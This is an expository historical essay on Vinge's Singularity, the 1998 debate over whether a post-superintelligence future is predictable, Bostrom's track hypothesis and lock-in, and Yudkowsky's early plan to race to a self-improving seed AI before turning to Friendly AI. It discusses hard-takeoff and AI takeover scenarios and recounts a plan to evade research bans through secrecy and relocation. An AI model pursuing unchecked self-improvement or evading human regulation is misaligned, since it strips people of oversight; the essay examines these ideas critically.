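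Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind. With enough time, people could in principle reach the same conclusions as a weakly superhuman mind, so such a mind would mostly bring forward discoveries that they might have made anyway. The opaque wall, his claim that the future will be incomprehensible, depends on strong superhumanity. His example of the dog doesn't show that strong superhumanity is possible. People can understand kinds of things that dogs can't, but it doesn't follow that another mind could understand kinds of things that people can't.

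Vinge nevertheless speculated that strongly superhuman beings would exchange information much faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and make a self larger or smaller to suit the problem. He found even the most benign version of this future intimidating. People might live forever, but a mind that never grew would seem like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that did grow might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had been. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which is based on separate, unchanging minds. If he was right, it would be hard to say which future to aim for.

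### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge placed his hopes for safety in what he called intelligence amplification, using computers and networks to make people more intelligent. He thought this was very likely an easier way to reach superhumanity than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. It was also already happening. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any existing written intelligence test.

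He wanted researchers to pursue this route deliberately and proposed a list of projects. Chess tournaments could admit teams of people and computers. Good had already suggested such teams in the 1960s, as Vinge discovered when he reread Good's paper for his 2003 notes. Other projects would let people use networks without sitting in one place, or connect computers to the brain. A link carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. Vinge thought the Internet was progressing fastest and might bring about the Singularity before anything else on the list.

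Vinge had hoped that these proposals would provide clearly safer approaches. By the end he was sure only that people should consider them and that they might give us more options. One early reader had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also worried that humans evolved to see competition as deadly, and that amplified people would keep this attitude. A mind built from scratch might be more benign. This undermines his reason for preferring amplification, since starting from the human brain makes the work easier but may also make the result more dangerous.

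### Initial conditions

Before turning to amplification, Vinge qualified his claim that nobody can prevent the Singularity. "We are the initiators", he wrote. He argued that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, and that people are free to set initial conditions that make the outcome less harmful. He admitted that it may not be clear what the right nudge is.

Anyone choosing between two ways to begin needs some reason to think that one is more likely to turn out well. If Vinge's wall is completely opaque, people can know nothing about the world after superintelligence, so they have no such reason, however much may depend on their choice. His advice is therefore useful only if people can know something about that world.

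In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that the value of foresight may depend on how long the takeoff lasts. A soft takeoff, which he thought might last more than a century, would allow planning and careful experiments, so people would not have to see far ahead. A hard takeoff would be like an avalanche and very hard to plan for. In the most nightmarish case he could imagine, two nations would race to build superhuman intelligence. The equivalent of decades of espionage might happen in the last few hours, after which people would have surrendered all control to very destructive goals.

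## The dispute over whether the future is unknowable, 1998 to 2008

Five years after Vinge's essay, his readers still disagreed about what he had claimed. The economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to examine any one topic critically. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. They included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, and Max More, a philosopher who had founded the Extropian movement. Good and Moravec received invitations but did not comment. Vinge replied to the comments, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join a debate on the Extropians' mailing list. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted eight of the comments in an anthology under the same title.

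Most people Vinge had talked to doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person, but Hanson's commentators mostly accepted that it was possible. Vinge noticed that they most often criticized his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

### Bostrom's three claims

Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, pointed out that people used "the singularity" for at least three different things, which he named and defined:

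- Verticality is a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability is a point in time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether Vinge's definition included them all. He asked whether it would count as a singularity if superhuman machines arrived and progress became extremely fast, but people could still predict what would happen. Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question, but wanted an answer so that people would stop talking past one another. Vinge replied that he saw Verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence and did not expect anything to become infinite.

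Bostrom's Unpredictability is nearly the same as the strong claim that Yudkowsky attributed to the event horizon school nine years later. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to include it in the definition of the singularity, because it created "a mental block". People who accept Unpredictability believe that they know very little about the world after the singularity and that nobody can learn more. Bostrom concluded that they would have no grounds for trying to steer it towards a good outcome.

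This follows from how expected value works. Suppose a government can fund either of two AI projects. If nobody can know anything about how the choice would affect the world after superintelligence, the government has no reason to think any later outcome is more likely under one project than the other. The expected value of what happens in that world is then the same for both projects.

Bostrom's objection doesn't prove Unpredictability is false, since a true belief can be discouraging. But it conflicts with Vinge's advice about setting initial conditions.

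Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a later essay from a futurist think tank, defends urgency even if the outcome is unpredictable, because we can expect profound changes without knowing what new intentions superintelligent beings will have. This argument could justify delay for someone who thinks a profound and random change would probably be for the worse, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two ways of building a superintelligence.

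In a post to the Extropians' list, Bostrom discussed Yudkowsky's view at the time, that the world after the singularity could take care of itself. Bostrom thought several futures might be possible, and that human choices before the singularity might determine which one happened. He wanted to understand the possibilities so people could try to bring about the one they liked best.

### The track hypothesis

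Bostrom thought people could predict some things about the world after superintelligence with reasonable confidence. For example, he expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Vinge had suggested that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations are too weird to interact with us. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, had considered the idea that a civilisation with self-replicating probes could spread at perhaps a tenth of the speed of light, and that we would notice if it reached us. At that speed, it could cross our galaxy in about a million years, a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age. But the absence of aliens doesn't confirm that advanced civilisations expand, because there may be none nearby, or they may not expand. In his reply to Brin, Vinge conceded that the self-destruction of intelligent species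 would explain the silence better than the Singularity would.

Bostrom's more ambitious prediction was the track hypothesis. *Attractors and Values* (Bostrom 1997) had illustrated it with a story that he called somewhat ludicrous. Suppose every civilisation like ours eventually produces one of two religions, A or B. Whichever appears uses drugs, electrodes and other technologies to keep its followers and win converts until it controls the Earth. It then turns as much of the universe as it can into whatever it values most, such as giant centrifuges inscribed with praise of its god. Someone who knew all this could predict that the universe would fill with the centrifuges of A or of B, without knowing when or exactly how. Bostrom called the two end states attractors and the courses of development that lead to them tracks. A civilisation is unlikely to leave its track unless a major outside event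 intervenes.

In his 1998 comment, he applied the idea to superintelligence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will create the superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values.
2. The superintelligence will not change its most fundamental values.
3. Its technology will give it a great ability to make the world fit those values.
4. The world will therefore tend to settle into the state that contains as much as possible of whatever the superintelligence values.
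5. Only a few values are plausible candidates, so there are only a few such states.

If this is right, forecasters can learn a lot about the distant future by working out which values will be influential when people build the first superintelligence. Bostrom's candidates in 1997 included maximizing total pleasure, maximizing consciousness and maximizing reproduction. He also listed annihilation, which could be an end state even if nobody wanted it. Longtermists later called the lasting dominance of some set of values "lock-in".

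Many people would have disputed the second step because they expected a sufficiently intelligent being to rebel and pursue a worthier goal. Bostrom replied that this tendency is at most a law of human psychology, and that a superintelligence need not have it. He thought a superintelligence could quite possibly have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into park benches, although he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one like that. He accepted that a superintelligence might end up with values its creators did not intend, but thought this could happen only if they made a serious mistake.

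The fourth step is weaker. If several superintelligences with different values compete or bargain, the result may be a compromise that maximises none of those values. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several, but he did not argue for this in his comment. He also treated a value as something to maximise, but a person who wants a garden and a few close friends does not usually want to fill the universe with gardens, and a machine with similarly modest values might leave most of the world alone.

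The hypothesis gives people a reason to act only if there is more than one track. Bostrom noted in 1997 that if all the civilisations we could turn ours into would meet a similar fate, we could not change the world in the long run. People could therefore have as little reason to try to influence a perfectly predictable future as a perfectly unpredictable one.

Even if we knew that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure, we might not be able to calculate what physical arrangement of the universe would achieve this, or imagine how its inhabitants would feel. Bostrom accepted that posthumans, the more-than-human beings of the future, might in this sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but he denied that this would prevent us from making useful predictions about them.

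### Goldfish and insects

Vinge used goldfish to illustrate how little people would understand of a posthuman world. Hanson thought the comparison ignored what scientists had learned about minds. He argued that goldfish don't understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Theorists of language and computing distinguish sharply between restricted systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. In his view, people became general thinkers when they acquired language, so a more capable mind need not be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

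Hanson also pointed out that groups of people already understand things that no single member does. He thought that even if new kinds of mind required new concepts, someone could probably explain those concepts to us. In his account, our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a wall.

Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, argued that people can carry out any computation that a machine can, so a broad-minded person with enough time and data could understand whatever a superhuman mind did. But a person can follow a computation without understanding it. Someone could work through every step of a chess program with pencil and paper and still not see why it gave up its queen. People might also lack the time, because superhuman minds might produce new ideas faster than anyone could learn the old ones.

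On the mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) considered a similar analogy, in which people are to posthumans as insects are to people. Insects probably don't understand anything, so he asked instead whether they can predict us in the terms that matter to them. A butterfly's instincts amount to a simple model of the world in which a large animal is a possible threat, and this model is right about people often enough to be useful. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have flourished alongside us without predicting most of what we do. Finney concluded that people might likewise be able to make some simple predictions about how posthumans will behave, even if their thoughts are far beyond our understanding.

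Finney's examples are encouraging partly because he chose insects that do well around people. Other insects have died out because people drained their marshes or cut down their forests, which they could not have foreseen by instinct. Insects also acquired their instincts through natural selection, in which huge numbers died while the survivors' behaviour improved. People would have to make predictions about a superintelligence before they had any such experience. His argument therefore supports the claim that weaker minds can predict something about stronger ones, but not that they can predict enough to be safe.

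The physicist Michael Nielsen considered the future predictable if we have a reason to think some outcomes more probable than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people could reasonably think it very likely. Nielsen thought we could at least rule out some outcomes of the Singularity, since signals almost certainly can't travel faster than light and computer scientists have proved that some problems are impossible to solve efficiently. He was less sure that anyone could say much about future politics or economics, which would matter more to the people living through it.

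### How quickly would the world change?

More had little doubt that people would eventually build machines of human-level intelligence, but he doubted that much more intelligent ones would quickly follow. He argued that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't yet used it to make anyone much more intelligent. A machine that only thought faster would still have a limited imagination and have to wait for the results of its experiments. He thought faster thinking would make little difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

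He also thought that even a sudden leap in intelligence would change the world gradually. A superintelligence would need money, equipment and the cooperation of people and companies that work slowly. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity seemed to improve, because they first had to reorganise their work. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

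More wrote that the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. This weakens his conclusion, because anyone who has a program and enough hardware can make copies of it. Programmers can also inspect and alter a program much more easily than surgeons can alter a brain, so the failure of human scientists to improve their own intelligence tells us only a little about what machines could do. His point about experiments, factories and institutions holds up better, because copying a program does not speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete.

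Hanson challenged the feedback loop with the example of an engineer who repeatedly makes himself 1% smarter, each gain helping him work faster on the next. If the first improvement takes a month and the task never gets harder, the engineer will complete infinitely many improvements in 101 months. But he will probably make the easiest improvements first. If each round is 1% harder than the last, every round will take a month, and his intelligence will double about every six years. If each round is 2% harder, the first doubling will take more than eight years and the second will take twice as long.

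Hanson thought the evidence suggested that such tasks do get harder. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen a great deal over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had helped engineers design better computers for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems had become harder as the tools improved. These examples count against an automatic explosion but don't rule one out, because people were still needed in every case, and the explosion is supposed to begin when machines can replace them.

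### Vinge's replies

Vinge reduced his position to two points. Creating superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second point is much weaker than saying that nobody can know anything about the world after superintelligence, and Bostrom could have accepted it without giving up any of his predictions.

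Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, but said his intuition still supported the stronger claim. But over the previous five or ten years, he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no more intelligent than a person. It would base its decisions on an enormous amount of unconscious work, and might seem to us like someone with extraordinarily good intuition. We might then be able to understand what such a being wanted without understanding how it found its answers.

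Hanson was mostly satisfied with this and moved the argument to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants, given another billion years, might build superhuman machines and become very hard to imagine. Vinge expected this within decades, with the transformation itself taking only a few years. Hanson thought Vinge had supported this timing mainly with his analogy between faster simulations and evolution. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

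Finney suggested that computers might not matter much until their total power rivalled that of all human brains. Hanson answered that if computing power then determined the rate of progress, the economy might double every two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge. Hanson's estimate was sceptical, but anyone who didn't believe in the Singularity would find such growth astonishing. Doubling every two years means growing by about 41% a year, whereas an economy that grows by 4% a year takes about 18 years to double.

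On 16 September, Vinge repeated his two points on the list and added that he had not specified what the post-human world would be like. Hanson replied "Uncle", meaning that he gave up, and complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge's dramatic opinions about dates and speed were apparently not part of the concept, and Hanson thought he was unwilling to defend them. Vinge had made his claim easier to accept but left his critics little to test.

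He still ranked the possibilities in posts collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff from a network of many small computers. He thought the next most likely was no Singularity at all, because people would fail to manage complex software. Two slower routes tied for third. One was intelligence amplification, and the other was "Metaman", in which people and their machines gradually form a single global being.

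Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff because it would be much safer. He already feared the race between two nations that he described again in his 2003 notes. He thought that other wars, even those involving weapons of mass destruction, would probably do little to stop technological progress, but that a hard takeoff during an arms race could be "a real extinction event".

He also wrote that if the takeoff is soft, speculating about what superhumans might be like is a matter of life and death. Such speculation might be at least as important before a hard takeoff, since people would have no time to correct their mistakes once the takeoff began. Speculating would also be harder in that case, because people could not study slightly superhuman machines first.

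Vinge kept to the milder claim in his slides of September 2005, where he described what lies beyond the Singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". He suggested a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and begin without obvious warning, perhaps as a side effect of an innocent experiment or a company's attempt to win a market. To make a soft takeoff more likely, he recommended public research on intelligence amplification, so that many thoughtful people could follow events and offer advice, though he did not claim this would slow the transition.

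In February 2007 Vernor Vinge gave a talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He had not changed his mind about how likely the Singularity was, but he described three futures without it: a return to the threat of nuclear war, a long and peaceful golden age, and a cycle of collapse and recovery. He recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance against disaster on Earth.

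In the same talk, Vinge returned to his stronger language and compared our attempts to imagine the world after the Singularity to a flatworm trying to imagine opera. He argued that this made long-term thinking almost impractical if the Singularity was coming, but that planning more than fifty years ahead could be very useful if it was not. Bostrom had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1998, arguing that choices made before the Singularity might determine everything that followed.

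### Predicting a stronger player

Followers of the event horizon school argued from chess that nobody can foresee the moves of a stronger player. In October 2008, Yudkowsky accepted this in posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog he wrote with Hanson, but denied that the future is therefore unpredictable. Someone who watches Garry Kasparov play an amateur can't foresee Kasparov's moves, but can be almost certain that Kasparov will win.

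Yudkowsky also gave an everyday example, in which a visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a friend who lives there. The visitor doesn't know which way the friend will go at each junction, but can still predict that they will arrive at the airport.

A spectator who can't predict Kasparov's moves can still expect him to win, because he selects moves for their results and does so better than his opponent. Suppose the spectator gives a probability to each of Kasparov's possible moves, and a machine then chooses moves at random with those probabilities. The machine's moves are as hard for the spectator to guess as Kasparov's, but the machine will soon blunder and lose to a good player, so ignorance about the moves is not what makes the prediction possible.

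This refutes the inference from "we cannot predict what a superintelligence will do" to "we cannot predict what will happen". It also explains how the track hypothesis could work. People who knew what a superintelligence valued could expect the world to end up with a lot of that, even if they could not foresee any of the machine's inventions. Vinge's milder claim still holds, since the machine's moves would be as surprising as before.

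The spectator's prediction depends on knowing that Kasparov wants to win. If he had secretly agreed to lose, the same skill would lead to a different result. The rules of chess define winning, but no such rules define success for a superintelligence. People could try to infer its goal from its behaviour, although in a hard takeoff they might see very little of that behaviour before the outcome was settled. Without knowing the goal, they could predict only that the machine would probably achieve it, and whatever else would follow from nearly any goal. Bostrom's forecast of space colonisation is a prediction of the second kind, because matter and energy are useful for most purposes.

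Skill also can't guarantee a win at noughts and crosses, because a competent child can always force a draw. A superintelligence might face similar problems, so a forecaster would need to know which goals it could achieve as well as which one it has. Even a correct prediction that Kasparov will win leaves open an enormous number of final positions, and a prediction that a machine will maximise happiness could leave open a similarly wide range of worlds, including some that people alive today would hate.

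Unlike the spectator, the builders of a superintelligence might be able to choose its goal. They could then influence the outcome without foreseeing how the machine would bring it about. But they would need a reliable way to give the machine the goal they had in mind, and neither the track hypothesis nor the chess example provides one.

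## The plan to reach the Singularity quickly, 1996 to 2000

In the mailing-list debate of 1998, Yudkowsky argued that the world after the Singularity could take care of itself. Two years earlier, when he was 17, he had published the practical conclusion that people should reach the Singularity as fast as possible. By 2000 he had written a plan to do this and founded an institute to carry it out. He developed these ideas among the Extropians, whose outlook explains much of the plan.

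### The Extropians

Max More and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The title, an invented opposite of entropy (the physical measure of disorder), stood for growth in life, intelligence and order. The Extropians were transhumanists, meaning they wanted people to use technology to overcome the limits of human nature. They saw ageing and death as technical problems, and some arranged to have their bodies frozen in case later doctors could revive them.

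*Extropianism*, a web page by a sympathiser, presents the movement as a response to "doomsayers" such as Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply. It points out that the price of wheat has fallen steadily for 200 years while the population has grown enormously. This is a fair answer to Malthus, but the falling price of wheat is not evidence about whether a new technology could be dangerous in itself.

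The Extropians were also individualists who distrusted authority. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) traced his movement back to "transhumanist anarchocapitalism" (which favours markets without a state), then to libertarian science fiction, and then to science and engineering. He wrote that people with this background felt very strongly about attempts to suppress technology.

Their mailing list, which hosted the 1998 debate, brought together people who later disagreed about what to do, among them Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky.

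### "Staring into the Singularity"

Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" in *Sites*, a post of 18 November. He said it would "forcibly drive home" how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and explain why discussing life after the Singularity was futile. He was 17, going by the birth date of 11 September 1979 given in the EA Forum's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no copy of the essay older than one updated in 2000, so some of the surviving wording may be later than 1996.

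The philosopher Chalmers (2010) quotes the essay's best-known passage as a short version of an argument that Solomonoff had made in 1985. Computing speed doubles every two "subjective" years of work, meaning years as the workers experience them. Once machines as capable as people do the work, faster computers give the workers more subjective time. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so they fit the next two subjective years into one calendar year, and the two after that into six months. The total wait is

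2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2/(1 − 1/2) = 4 years

After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and the series will end in less than a day and a half. After twenty, they are about a million times as fast, and the series will end in two minutes. This is the same hyperbolic growth as in the population curve, but in steps.

The sum assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each one takes *r* times as much subjective work as the last, the total is 4/(2 − *r*) years, as long as *r* is below 2. With *r* = 1.5, the total is eight years. With *r* = 2, every doubling takes two years, as it did before the machines took over, and above 2 progress slows down. Hanson's engineer, whose improvements to himself get steadily harder, faces the same problem.

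The series also assumes that every step in making a faster computer speeds up along with the designers' thoughts. If designers spend one of the original two years thinking and the other waiting for factories and tests, faster thinking can shorten only the first. Ten doublings then take about 12 years instead of 20, and the pace never rises above one doubling a year. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a later post, asks how much slower Intel's engineers would work if they had only the computers of 1998. The post calls it "way off base" to expect progress to fall to about its 1998 level, which suggests that the designers' computers are only one of several things that set the pace.

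Physical limits would also stop the series eventually, but this matters less because a limit after twenty doublings would still leave machines a million times as fast as the first ones.

In the essay's opening, reprinted in Papworth's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), Yudkowsky calculates a date of 2021 for the Singularity from then-current computing speeds, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. He adds that he would like to reach it sooner. Like Moravec's forecast, the calculation assumes that the right software will be ready when the hardware is. Papworth compared it to a joke forecast that Elvis impersonators would make up a third of the world's population by 2019. The comparison is a valid objection to merely extending a curve, but Yudkowsky also gave a reason for the growth. A critic therefore has to show that the feedback would fail, as it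 does when *r* is 2 or more.

### The interim meaning of life

In his announcement, Yudkowsky summed up the essay's advice, to get to the Singularity as fast as possible, as an "Interim Meaning Of Life". Yudkowsky (1999) later wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". He thought nobody would deny that something smarter than humans might appear within a few million years, so people might as well accept that technology could produce it. But a person can accept this and still deny that producing it is anyone's role.

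*The Singularitarian Principles* contains more of the moral reasoning. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People do not yet know what is ultimately worth doing. Everyone in the past lacked arguments that later thinkers discovered, and there are probably just as many left to discover.
2. A more intelligent mind would find more of those arguments.
3. If there is a right goal, such a mind would find it and act on it.
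4. The best thing to do in the meantime is to create one.

The goal is "interim" because the superintelligence will replace it with a better one. The third step also resolves an apparent conflict in Yudkowsky's position. If nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to hurry towards it. He could recommend haste because he was confident that the most intelligent inhabitants of that world would be good.

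Yudkowsky (1998) wrote on the list that if something is objectively the moral thing to do, "we can rely on the Post-Singularity Entities" to be bound by the same reasoning. He admitted that there would be a real problem if they were not bound by morality. Bostrom replied in December 1998 that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and that he did not see why that combination should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence.

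A few wicked geniuses don't prove much about much smarter minds, but Yudkowsky still needed a reason to think that intelligence guarantees goodness. The first two steps give reason to think only that a superintelligence would *know* what is right. It might know this and still want something else, such as Bostrom's universe of park benches, in which case the third step and the conclusion fail.

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had once been sure that superintelligence implied superior ethics. He still thought this was probably true, but no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness or love to a human. The surviving copy dates from April 2001, so he may have added this doubt after the original version. He also considered what he called a Shiva-Singularity, in which any superintelligence would certainly exterminate humanity. He wrote that even this might be a goal all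 of humanity could share, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of humanity, or of their own children, has no reason to agree.

His other moral reason for speed was that about 150,000 people die every day, and he believed that a superintelligence could end death, poverty, cruelty and every other evil. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to survive until that happened.

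The figure comes to about 55 million deaths a year, or 0.9% of the people alive in 2000. If only the people alive then matter, and a good superintelligence would save everyone still living, a year's delay would have to raise the chance of a good outcome by about 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. Bostrom, who also counted the people who might live in the future, later concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Yudkowsky did not think he had to choose between the two, because he expected delay to make a good outcome less likely.

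### A race against nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out how he hoped to reach the Singularity. He defined success as the existence of at least one "transhuman" powerful enough to avert disaster and lead the way forward. Any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, so that the Singularity could never happen, would be a failure. He thought a widespread war with billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure.

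The risk of extinction was therefore already a reason for the plan before Yudkowsky turned to AI safety. He expected extinction to come from nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials at the scale of molecules, which he thought would inevitably lead to a very short planet-wide war. In the *Principles* he wrote that sooner or later someone would create "either a superweapon or a superintelligence", and that people could only choose which came first. He favored superintelligence because it could at least have a conscience. Good had likewise argued that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

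Yudkowsky wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He chose these dates because he thought 2010 was probably the deadline for building it before more destructive technologies arrived, and he did not claim they were the likeliest dates. Such a deadline is no evidence that anyone can do the work in time. It also depended on the danger arriving when he expected, and nobody had built the weapons he feared by 2010, or even by 2026.

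The argument for a race also works only if AI is safer than nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had seen people argue the reverse, that nanotechnology was the key to the future and AI would inevitably exterminate humanity. If they were right, his plan would cause the disaster it was meant to avoid. The plan therefore depended on the belief that a superintelligence would be good.

Someone who feared nanotechnology so much might have been expected to try to slow it down. Yudkowsky refused and gave several reasons:

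- If people who fear different technologies attack each other's work, they will all lose to less thoughtful groups.
- A ban in the Western democracies would leave development to rogue states or terrorists.
- Politicians who learned to regulate nanotechnology would go on to regulate AI.
- Nobody understands the future well enough to steer it this way. He compared the attempt to steering a car by shooting out its tyres, and asked how he could know that AI would not need hardware made with nanotechnology.

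The second reason is close to Vinge's argument against bans and has the same weakness, which is that governments might agree to stop and check on one another. Yudkowsky supported efforts to stop dangerous technologies from spreading, as with nuclear weapons, and opposed only efforts to stop their development. But if governments can keep a weapon from most of the world for decades, they can delay at least some of the danger, which makes the deadline for AI less urgent.

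### The route to a seed AI

The plan centred on a seed AI, a program that is at first less able than a human but can redesign itself. Each redesign would make it better at the next, until it was more intelligent than any person and could decide for itself what to do. Yudkowsky's model for it was Eurisko, which he called the best existing example of a seed AI. Eurisko, written by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, discovered new rules of thumb for playing games and designing computer chips.

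He worked backwards from this goal. On 28 April 1999 he noted that he might be able to map the whole path, because he had seen how a new programming language could lead to a program that improves its own code. The language, Flare, would make complicated software easier to write. Alongside it, volunteers would develop Aicore, a free AI framework whose first version would help programmers find bugs. He compared human programmers to blind painters because the human brain has no part that perceives code the way the visual cortex perceives images.

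Companies would adopt the tools to save money. Yudkowsky said information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, and he expected the savings to create an industry whose improvements would be added back to Aicore. A research project would then use them to build the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers. He called this the Last Program.

Yudkowsky openly admitted that little of this existed. He accused himself of "aggravated vaporware", meaning he was advertising software nobody had written. Flare had half a megabyte of notes but no final design, and the first version of Aicore was "simply an idea". The commercial steps at least involved products that programmers might want. The step from useful tools to a mind that could redesign itself had no comparable support, because Eurisko had never come close to this.

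He also planned for opposition. He thought a complete ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States, but wanted copies of all the work stored in several countries so that the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If governments banned the research, the programmers might have to work in secret and use encryption to exchange code anonymously. He had already dropped the idea of running the Last Program on computers across the Internet, mainly because the publicity would invite regulation.

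He wrote that the easiest path would involve rich believers in Silicon Valley, supercomputer companies that either shared the goal or turned "a blind eye", and no interference from politicians. He thought this path was probably unavailable because the idea was too powerful to stay within a small group. For the same reason, he called the ethics of leaving out "the average guy" somewhat moot. But expecting people to hear about a project does not give them a say in it, and the plan would have let a few programmers and donors decide something that affected everyone.

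### The Singularitarians and their institute

The word "Singularitarian" was older than Yudkowsky's movement. According to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, the Extropian Mark Plus coined it, and Yudkowsky asked him for "ownership of the word". It had meant someone who believed in the Singularity. Yudkowsky changed it to mean someone who works to bring the Singularity about, and treated four of his nine principles as part of the definition:

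- **Singularity:** Singularitarians want technology to create greater-than-human intelligence, though they may disagree about what will follow.
- **Activism:** They look for ways to help, and create them if none exist.
- **Ultratechnology:** They regard the Singularity as a natural event that people can cause, with no magic or destiny involved.
- **Globalism:** They are willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity. Someone who wants to become a god and leave everyone else behind does not qualify.

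The other five described what most Singularitarians believed, including the hope of endless growth for every human being and the refusal to suppress technology. A person could follow Globalism while expecting the Singularity to kill everyone, as long as they accepted their own death too. The principle therefore ruled out private gain but did not require anyone to ask the rest of humanity for permission.

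One of the five, Independence, concerned how members should work together. If Alice gives Bob a million dollars for his plan and Bob hires Carol to write an AI, Alice is not Bob's patron and Carol owes Bob no obedience. Each is pursuing their own goal and using the others to reach it. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not yet know how well this would work in practice.

*The Plan to Singularity* proposed a non-profit institute that would begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people. Yudkowsky did not count on small donations, since even charities that ask for them typically get 80% of their money from a few large donors. In the long run he hoped to rely on Silicon Valley millionaires.

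The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in July 2000 with funding from the Internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins and his wife Sabine. Yudkowsky then added a note to the plan, calling much of it obsolete. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the Institute did not intend to develop its software in the open, and that a private team would now build the seed AI in three stages. He had originally argued that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, and kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he expected. Within a year he had begun to doubt that a superintelligence would be good unless its builders made it so.

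## Friendly AI, the hope of managing the outcome, 2001 to 2025

Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for a self-improving AI whose builders design it to be benevolent and to stay that way. In December 1998, when someone on the Extropians' list wanted to make sure that superintelligences would be kind to humans, Yudkowsky replied that this would be "every bit as immoral as torturing little children to death". At the time he still trusted superintelligences to work out for themselves what was right. By April 2001 he had drafted a long document on how to make an AI kind.

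### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Most of the evidence for this change comes from posts that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. He warned readers that he was unsure of the order of events and could hardly bear to look at his old writing. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructed his 1997 reasoning about the possibility that life has no meaning for a superintelligence to discover. If it has none, every outcome has a value of zero, so the possibility cannot affect which action has the highest expected value. He concluded that people could ignore it, and that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was.

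The idea behind this argument is sound. If two actions would turn out equally well in some possible case, that case can't help anyone choose between them, however probable it is. But Yudkowsky was mistaken about what makes a life meaningless. He had assumed that if something is right, any sufficiently intelligent mind will feel compelled to do it, and that if no argument compels every mind, nothing matters. People can care about staying alive without an argument that would move every possible mind.

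Eliezer Yudkowsky began to see the problem in 2000, when it occurred to him that people might prefer not to be killed even if life was meaningless. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls that he could have replied that nothing makes it right to respect people's preferences in a meaningless world. But anyone who still wanted to survive would have a reason to oppose his project and support a rival one. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute and would probably prefer to live either way. So he began working out a fallback morality, in case a superintelligence found no goals by pure reason. He saw this as a small repair to a nearly perfect theory, but it made him think for the first time about how to write a morality into a program.

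For about two years he treated Friendly AI as insurance and kept most of the old strategy. He still wanted the Institute to start programming as soon as it had enough money.

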